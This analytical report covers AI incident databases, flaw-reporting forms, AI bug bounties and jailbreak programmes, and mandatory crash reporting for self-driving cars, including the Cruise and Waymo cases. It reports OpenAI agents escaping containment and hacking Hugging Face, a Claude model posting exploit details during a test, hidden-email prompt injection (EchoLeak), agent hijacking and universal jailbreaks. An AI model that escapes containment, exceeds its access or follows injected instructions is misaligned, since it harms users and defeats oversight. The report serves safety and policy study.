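Some facts about incidents are also missing. Companies have not published some of them, such as the version of the model, and others are lost because nobody kept the logs or someone destroyed them. It may be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. A reporting law could make companies disclose the unpublished facts, but it can't recover the lost ones. The editors advise recording incidents anyway and labeling what is uncertain, which seems right, since waiting for certainty would leave the database nearly empty.

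### The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of editors to collect news articles, determine whether they describe an incident or a hazard, and explain the decision. In early December 2026 the monitor showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

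Part of the difference comes from the OECD monitor's broader criteria. Its software labelled one article a hazard because it discussed possible espionage and disinformation, although the article reported no actual event. Duplication accounts for another part. Between 21 July and 6 August 2026 the monitor produced six entries that wholly or partly concerned the Hugging Face breach, among them OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). Some added new facts. The first bears the date of OpenAI's announcement, a day before Atherton's entry, so automation may have recorded the event a day sooner while splitting it into six entries.

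The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type of risk, under categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the same method. A language model can classify every entry, which human annotators haven't managed. But because the tracker and the database contain the same incidents, a rise in some kind of harm that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

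| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mostly press reports, from public submissions and editors' research | News articles | Entries in the AI Incident Database |
| Selection | Human editors | Software | None of its own |
| Classification | People and software | Software | Language model |
| Coverage | Harms and near harms, including old ones | Incidents and hazards in the news | Same as the AI Incident Database |

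Combining the AI Incident Database with other collections leaves some of the same gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from the database, the OECD monitor and the public AIAAIC repository, all of which rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. All three probably undercount harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produce a single event to report. None of the 1,331 incidents included a child's own account, and each came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

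### Why the count rises

Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October 2025 covers 101 new incident numbers. Atherton reported 108 for the next three months and 148 for May to July 2026, and the database added about 210 more by mid-November. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI is rapidly becoming more dangerous.

An event has to get through much the same steps as the pharmacy's reports before it becomes an entry. In the list in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the last two are that the database must pick up the report and judge it within scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is likely to get through. Roughly,

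new entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database.

In a hypothetical year, people use AI three times as much as the year before, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists and editors catch twice the share of harms. New entries triple (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), even though each use is safer and total harm rises by only half.

Press attention can distort the count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that public interest in AI brings in more reports, and that this increase looks like a result of growing use. Journalists may also stop writing about ordinary failures as AI becomes routine. The OECD monitor has recently recorded more media attention to AI incidents, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

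The editors' work also affects the count. Fewer than two in five of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026 are dated to those months. Incident 1857, one of the latest numbers on the AI Incident Database, involves a Massachusetts man who lost his driving licence in 2011 because of facial recognition software. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through local coverage and added a cluster of older cases, but warned readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such incidents happen there.

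The mix of incidents is also skewed. Of the 346 cases the database logged for 2025, 179 involved deepfakes, according to Cybernews figures reported by TechRound (2026). Journalists can find a fake video of a politician, which is made to be seen, much more easily than a wrong dose suggested in a private chat.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct for these problems. Its model divides the number of incidents by an estimate of how much people use the systems, adjusts for events that nobody has reported yet, and uses Google search trends to separate bursts of public attention from changes in risk. The approach is sensible, but the estimates of use and reporting delay are rough. McGregor's slides describe such up-to-date estimates as possible "but also super hard".

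### After the announcement

The AI Incident Database added the laboratory incidents of 2026 after they were publicly disclosed, in every case where the dates can be compared. The entry for Incident 1604 followed OpenAI's announcement by one day and Hugging Face's by six. The editors numbered the three Anthropic incidents and the British institute's tests after the end of July, when their sources were already public. Incident 1613, in which a Claude model reportedly posted details of an exploit to public websites during an Anthropic test, is dated 7 April, but its number is higher than 1604, so it probably entered the database at least fifteen weeks later.

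The database's editors work from public sources, so they could not have warned OpenAI or Hugging Face about the July attack. The database's value depends on whether other people use its entries to prevent similar attacks.

Researchers use the database's entries. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents and found the entries useful for more than preventing technical failures, because they also record how institutions responded and whom the public held responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. If a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the comparison could not show whether the incident had cost it nothing or had a cost it did not disclose.

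There is less evidence of action by regulators and developers. McGregor credits the database with helping to lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led to work on international standards. The database's "Risk Checklists" let people look up past incidents involving systems like their own. But it is hard to find clear cases where an entry led a regulator to open an investigation or a developer to change a model. Many entries include a company's response, but OpenAI was responding to the attack on Hugging Face, not to the database's entry on it, Incident 1604. Wei and Heim think that such databases need support from industry and government to contribute much to safety, and note that most of the top contributors to this one come from civil society.

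### What an engineer would still need to know

An engineer may learn from an entry that an agent leaked private data, but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had. "Cognitive errors" are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, a term that describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

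Telling these causes apart requires evidence that public entries mostly lack:

- Activity logs, which are transcripts that also cover the software around the model.
- The exact model version, records of recent changes and documentation of the surrounding software.
- Details of the tools, including what they let the agent do, what they returned and any errors.

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an incoming email could make Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the problem. The public record doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside text might help in the first case but do little in the second. Without the logs and a record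 of the fix, outsiders also can't judge whether the fix was adequate or how much risk remains.

The same gap makes classification crude. One database entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Fuller records might show whether the model learned this behavior from the instructions given to human raters, which a developer could correct.

Logs contain private conversations and details that attackers could use, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs, the model version and basic tool information in incident reports, while developers keep fuller records for investigators. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policy. If an investigator first learned of a customer's case from a database entry fifteen weeks later, the logs kept by default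 could already have been deleted. Even complete logs have limits, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

### Reluctant companies and CSET's hybrid system

The companies that have this evidence also have a reason not to write it up. A plaintiff who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and an honest internal account of a failure, which courts can make the company hand over, may supply much of the proof. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a result that could affect about 2,000 other pending lawsuits. McGregor concludes that those "most capable of understanding AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them".

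The incentive is real, though McGregor doesn't measure how much information it suppresses. Many companies keep complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of serious incidents in 2026. The argument therefore seems better at explaining why companies rarely share their records than at showing that they keep none.

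McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make one company's product safer, but a competitor with the same flaw wouldn't learn about it. McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because they already share information about software vulnerabilities and companies have less to fear from it. This would at first leave out failures that don't involve an attack, such as the pharmacy chatbot's wrong doses.

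CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a broader system, in which independent bodies would receive three kinds of report under common rules. Companies would have to report certain incidents by law, individuals and organisations could voluntarily report incidents the law doesn't cover, and the public and journalists would have an easy way to report what they see. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. In the pharmacy example, the law might require a report of the child's hospital admission, an engineer could voluntarily report a concern about misread decimals, and the father could report his near miss through the public channel.

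Dixon and Frase's most striking evidence for legal duties to report comes from New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. Compulsion probably explains only part of this difference, because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Dixon and Frase also say New York's data led to new procedures that helped cut operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

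The federal hospital survey showed that a legal duty doesn't guarantee reports either. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries pursue both learning and accountability, and suggest that separate systems for each may be necessary. This supports having several channels, as long as whoever receives the voluntary reports cannot punish the people who send them, as James Reason advised.

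## Flaw reports and bug bounties for outside testers

Outside testers usually have evidence that entries in an incident database lack, because they know what they asked the model, which version answered and how often it failed. But they often don't know where to send it. While Longpre and colleagues were building FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws, AI researchers asked them several times whom to tell about flaws that affected more than one developer's models. The answer was often to fill in a separate form for each company.

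### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting channels field by field. Some were run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some by public databases such as the AI Incident Database, and others by bodies that coordinate fixes for software flaws, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including developers who receive reports and security researchers who write them.

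Many AI researchers did not know what channels existed for reporting flaws, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were particularly obscure. Those who did know could easily pick the wrong one, since a developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Some people instead use social media to post jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should block. Only three of the 12 channels accepted anonymous reports.

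The forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on one from MITRE, an American nonprofit. Most had a field for the model's name but not for other details a developer needs, such as the exact version and whether the person was using the developer's own website or another company's product. Only two had a field for whether the flaw was already public, although recipients considered this critical in deciding which reports to handle first.

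Reports also tend to stay with whoever receives them first. Eight of the channels had some process for passing reports on, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell competitors about a flaw, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have it too.

### FLARE-AI, field by field

FLARE-AI starts with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the report and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing such material as evidence can be illegal.

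The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, which determines the questions that follow. A tester who found that the pharmacy's model misreads doses would file a hazard report if nobody had been hurt yet, or an incident report after the child's hospital admission. A flaw that let an attacker read other customers' questions would be a vulnerability, or a security incident once somebody had used it.

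The reporter then identifies the system, chooses the kinds of harm involved and describes what happened. People who don't know which model is behind a product can choose "unknown", as the mother in the pharmacy example could. The form has separate questions about severity for an individual and for society, because researchers pointed out that a flaw like sycophancy can look minor in one conversation and still do serious damage across millions of conversations.

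Only six fields are compulsory, out of as many as 30. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so most of the detail is optional:

- a session identifier, which lets the developer find the stored conversation
- steps for reproducing the flaw, and figures on how often it occurs
- the policy that the behaviour may violate
- files of evidence, each with its own description
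- whether and when the reporter plans to publish

At the end, the reporter can download the report or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the reporter's earlier answers and converts the report into the different formats recipients use. It does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of reports about unrepaired flaws.

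There isn't much evidence yet on how well this works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as the "unknown" option and pop-up definitions of technical terms. This was a good way to find confusing questions, but it could not show whether more people will report flaws or whether developers will fix them sooner, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. The participants were also experts who had agreed to help, so they would probably put up with more than a worried parent would.

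### Three ideas from software security

FLARE-AI grew out of a broader plan from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Its 34 authors, who included people from Google, Microsoft and several universities, wanted AI developers to adopt three practices common in software security.

One proposal is a standard flaw report, along with rules of engagement that tell testers what they may and may not do. Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a report about a model's outputs include how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. "The model misread 60 of these 400 labels" is much more useful to an engineer than one screenshot of a wrong dose.

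They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. These programmes would pay bounties for useful findings and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. Testers should be able to report anonymously and still answer questions while the developer investigates.

The last proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect many companies. It would send each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and set a date after which the public could read about the flaw. This would spare the tester a lot of work. But many people use products without knowing which developer's model is inside, so the center would struggle to find every affected business, such as a pharmacy, unless developers told it who their customers were.

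FLARE-AI provides much of the standard report and some of the coordination. It can deliver a report to ten developers at once, but it cannot set them a deadline or check whether they have acted.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, which opened in 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000, excluded model safety. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI excluded it because safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for reports of one kind of safety failure, the universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. It is enough like a bug because a developer can check whether the technique gets answers to a fixed list of questions.

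Anthropic's top reward has risen from $15,000 in its August 2024 round to $35,000 in the ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which focuses on biological threats. Accepted applicants receive the test questions and free access to a copy of the protected model. Anthropic pays them on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the safeguards, reports that the company increased rewards for universal techniques, cut them for narrower ones and required testers to estimate how long they had spent.

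OpenAI ran similar rounds for single models until July 2026, when it replaced them with a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A separate Safety Bug Bounty, opened to the public in March (OpenAI, 2026), excludes jailbreaks. It mainly covers flaws in agents, such as when an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak their private information. Quinn reported a maximum of $7,500 for flaws in agent products. OpenAI's programme for ordinary software security pays the most, and its payments rose in November, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

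| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI safety | Mainly harmful behaviour by agents | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI security | Flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |

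The maximum security bounty is for exceptional findings, and most critical flaws in core products earn a base payment of at most $30,000. Even so, a tester who could look for either security flaws or agent safety flaws has a financial reason to choose security.

It is hard to find out what the current programmes have discovered. Neither company's description of its biology programme gives the number of participants or valid findings. The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI for not revealing which reports it accepts or why. Low payouts might therefore mean that the safeguards are strong, which the essay considers most likely, that few people are looking for flaws, or that OpenAI judges reports harshly.

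Older rounds were more open. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a protected version of Claude, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026) reported that by January 2026, Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of a newer system after 1,700 hours of testing. That suggests the safeguards improved, though hours are a rough measure of effort because an expert may get as much done in one hour as a beginner does in many.

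### The Amazon report that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a flaw report that reached the US government without going through a bounty led to export controls on an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and imposed the controls on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

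Outside testers were the first to know about the flaw, and the government acted within three days of the release. Anthropic did not explain how the report reached the government. Before the release, governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's jailbreak was much narrower.

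Anthropic spent about the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day.

The flaw may not have been serious enough to justify this response. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained little from the bypass. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is sensible and other laboratories could repeat it. The government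 did not have this comparison when it had to decide, and the two sides had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total score places the jailbreak in one of five levels, from informational to critical, and reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically placed in the lowest level. For example, getting a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

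By that standard, Amazon's report would probably rank low. The standard is reasonable, but Anthropic proposed it just after losing nearly three weeks of service because of the report, so other people should check its cutoffs. The scale also doesn't cover the pharmacy's wrong doses, which happen without an attacker.

### Failures that happen on demand

Bounties are valuable mainly because they bring developers flaws that can be reproduced. Developers can investigate such a flaw without the person who found it, and can test a repair by trying the same thing again. Anthropic could report a 99% success rate for its new filter because it had Amazon's technique to run against it.

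Rules that require flaws to be reproducible exclude those that occur only occasionally. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. Under such a rule, the tester who got 60 wrong doses from 400 smudged labels would earn nothing, because the model failed only 15% of the time. The tester might still qualify by submitting one label that the model nearly always misreads, but then the developer would not learn how often the model misreads smudged labels in general.

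Rare flaws are even harder to reproduce. Suppose the model misreads a clear label one time in a thousand. An engineer who tries to reproduce the error 20 times has a 98% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet with hundreds of thousands of customers, the error would happen hundreds of times. The best solution is a report that gives the failure rate and the test set, as Longpre and Appel recommend, because the developer can check a rate without having to reproduce a particular error.

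Testers can't show gradual harm, such as the effect of months of flattering replies, by submitting a single answer. Other flaws are dangerous mainly in settings that a tester at home can't see, such as a pharmacy at night. Bounties with a fixed list of questions find only the failures that the developer already thought to ask about.

Payment rules also discourage people from confirming one another's findings. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first report of a flaw. That is sensible for software, where a second report adds little, but later reports of a jailbreak are evidence that attackers could find it too.

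### What a tester can expect to earn

A tester who needed 100 hours for a 5% chance of winning $25,000 would earn an average of $1,250 (0.05 × $25,000), or $12.50 an hour, and would get nothing 19 times out of 20. These numbers are invented but not absurd. At that success rate, 1,700 hours of work would produce no universal jailbreak about 42% of the time.

Competition lowers testers' expected pay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) originally promised $25,000 only to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, with smaller awards possible for partial success. If 20 testers compete for a single $25,000 prize, and each spends 100 hours and has a 5% chance of success, the chance that anyone wins is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Each tester then earns about $8 an hour on average, and the company pays an average of about $16,000 for 2,000 hours of expert testing.

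OpenAI's increase of the prize to $50,000 helps because it doubles these hourly rates. But a bounty still appeals most to people who expect to succeed quickly. An expert with a 40% chance of success in the same 100 hours could expect $100 an hour from the original prize. Others take part out of curiosity, for their reputation, or because an employer pays them. Developers could attract a wider range of testers by paying a modest fee for well-documented failed attempts, which are useful evidence that a safeguard held.

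### Who decides that a tester acted in good faith

Testers who find flaws without an invitation may be breaking the developer's terms of service. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets warn that bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" can deter researchers when companies interpret them broadly. HackerOne wants good-faith AI research to be exempt from US copyright restrictions, and it wants the Justice Department to give AI researchers the same protection it gives security researchers. HackerOne runs bounty programmes, so it would benefit from more testing, but many academics want similar changes.

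A company's promise not to sue outside testers can protect them less than it seems to. In its security policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic therefore decides who is protected, and the promise doesn't stop it from closing a tester's account. The policy is also about flaws in infrastructure and code. Anthropic invites people to email jailbreaks to a different address, and they can't be sure that the same protection applies.

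Longpre and Appel would reverse the default, so that a developer could take legal action only if it had evidence that the tester had broken the rules. Developers can fairly object that anyone caught attacking a system can claim to be a researcher, and that a question about a dangerous virus looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or from someone who wants to use the answer.

That is a good reason to have clear rules and to vet people before they test the most dangerous subjects, but the developer doesn't have to be the only judge. At the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, the organisers of a public test called Generative Red Team 2 gave participants a written account of each model's intended use, and an independent panel mediated disputes, as Longpre and colleagues describe. A standing panel could do something similar for bounties, but its approval would not bind a prosecutor, which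 is why HackerOne also wants changes in law and government policy.

### Secrecy after the repair

Participants in Anthropic's safety bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. They cannot reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even if the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement for its April 2026 biology round covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

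Anthropic's rules for ordinary security flaws are much looser. Its policy supports researchers' right to publish flaws once they have agreed the timing with the company, and lets them report similar flaws to other organisations. So a tester who finds a weakness in Anthropic's software can warn OpenAI about a similar one, but a tester who finds a universal jailbreak through the safety programme needs Anthropic's permission. This is odd, because jailbreaks are a standard example of flaws that work on several companies' models.

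The case for secrecy is strong when a flaw concerns biological weapons, because publishing the technique could help someone do irreversible harm. A repair to Claude doesn't protect the users of other models, which is a reason both to keep the technique secret and to tell other developers privately and soon. Research that Longpre and colleagues cite suggests that outside disclosure has made companies release repairs to ordinary software much faster. A coordination centre with a firm timetable might keep some of that pressure on developers without making the technique public.

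The danger of publishing a technique does not justify hiding how many valid reports a programme has received, how long the repairs took, or how many other developers heard about the flaws. Contests that cover several companies are another way to find shared flaws. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the security firm had launched one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

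### Too many reports to read

Testers can now have a model search for flaws and write the reports, and some send whatever it produces. On 1 October 2026 Google announced that it would stop accepting most reports to its bounty for open-source software until 2027. Automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were invalid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

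Google's other bounties, including the one for AI products, remained open. But Google is experienced at running bounties, and paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). A newer or smaller programme could struggle to keep up much sooner. Suppose a team spends half an hour on each of 40 weekly reports and finds 10 valid ones, which is two hours per valid report. If 400 machine-written reports also arrive, and four of them are valid, the team spends 220 hours reading that week, or nearly 16 hours per valid report.

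Banning AI-assisted reports would be a mistake, because AI tools also find real flaws. In September 2026, researchers from the small firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported. Asking for proof makes more sense. Anthropic's security bounty requires testers to confirm each flaw and supply a working demonstration, and staff may close AI-written reports that are false or only theoretical. OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports and offers larger bonuses to testers in the higher tiers of its loyalty scheme.

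Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI suggested software that recognises near-identical reports, which would save reading time. Developers should still count the duplicates instead of discarding them, and they also need a separate queue for ordinary users. Requiring a working demonstration is meant to stop invented bugs, but it would also exclude a report from a mother who saw a model give one wrong dose and cannot reproduce it.

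## Crash reports for self-driving cars and confidential reports in aviation

A bug bounty relies on voluntary reports. For self-driving cars, the US government instead requires companies to report certain crashes, even if no one has complained. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected these reports since 2021, so there are five years of evidence on what such a rule produces.

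### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021. Before then, the agency learned about crashes late and unevenly, because manufacturers differed in what they reported. The Order binds only the companies it names. In May 2026 there were 106, including Ford, Ferrari and the chip designer Nvidia.

It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving within set conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human has to watch the road throughout. Companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a system that hands control back to the driver at the last moment still counts. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

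| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the car crashed alone or hit something | 15th of the next month | No report |

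The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of a crash, which includes an unverified complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. A company therefore can't postpone its report until its engineers agree that the crash happened. It can be fined up to $27,874 a day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA amended the Order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 version abolished a one-day deadline for some crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and dropped the monthly report for companies with nothing to report. NHTSA received fourteen public comments when it sought to renew the scheme in 2026. Most were supportive, but many included requests for changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the Order as it was and said it planned to turn it into a permanent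 regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

The same notice estimates that companies will file 9,574 reports a year, each taking about two hours. Of these, 3,704 would be first reports of driver-assistance crashes, 2,810 five-day reports about automated driving systems, 2,615 monthly reports about less serious crashes, and the rest updates. NHTSA says the driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations but gives no number.

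### Crash counts without mileage

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A robotaxi company that reports 200 crashes in a year could therefore have a lower crash rate than one that reports 40. If the first company's cars drove 50 million miles and the second's drove 5 million, the rates would be 4 and 8 crashes per million miles.

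Mileage figures would not make the comparison reliable either, because companies report only the crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and often receives sensor data at once. A manufacturer that sells cars with driver assistance may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. If the second company in the example learns of only half its crashes, its true rate is 16 per million miles. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that better data collection can make a company look worse for this reason. This is similar to the sleep specialist's problem in the AI scribe study.

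NHTSA defends leaving mileage out by saying that the Order is an early-warning system for defects and that it can demand mileage when it investigates. That is partly fair, because one report of a car driving over a pedestrian is worth following up however many miles the cars have driven. But journalists and the public also use the published files, and they can't demand the mileage. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outside engineer would probably want those three most.

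### What Cruise did not tell regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. According to Cruise, the car's software classified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

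More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Fortune (2024) reports that staff intended to play the whole video at the meetings, but connection problems sometimes prevented it. Even when the video did play in full, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that they preferred to let the "video speak for itself", and that two people who knew the footage said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise showed journalists an incomplete version because it was intent on shifting blame to the human driver.

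Cruise's first written report to NHTSA under the Order also left out the dragging. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Cruise's later "30-Day Report" did mention it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, according to Self Drive News.

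Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had not intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, technical difficulties, bad judgement and an "us versus them" mentality, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). This finding, from a firm Cruise was paying, now looks generous. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, about 1% of the maximum. Losing the permits was probably the heavier penalty, because it stopped Cruise from running driverless cars in its home city.

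Because of the duty to report, NHTSA heard about the crash almost immediately, but the account it received omitted the most important safety fact, that the car had moved with a person under it. The omission came to light because several agencies were investigating the same crash, which happened on a public street, involved an injured woman and was recorded on video. NHTSA relies on this kind of cross-checking. It rejected commenters' proposals for independent verification of companies' reports because verification would delay the reports, and because it can already compare them with police reports, news stories and complaints.

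### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers have to wait. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this failure to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and afterwards a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, but engineers recognised the pattern only in October, when they investigated a rise in such events. On 30 October, 38 days after the first case, a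 company committee decided to issue a fix. Every affected car had it by 17 November.

No car hit anything, so the Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report any of this. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so there had probably been other cases.

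The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin school district in Texas to review footage from its buses' stop-arm cameras. Its bus drivers had not reported anything about Waymo, a district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and its lawyers listed them in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

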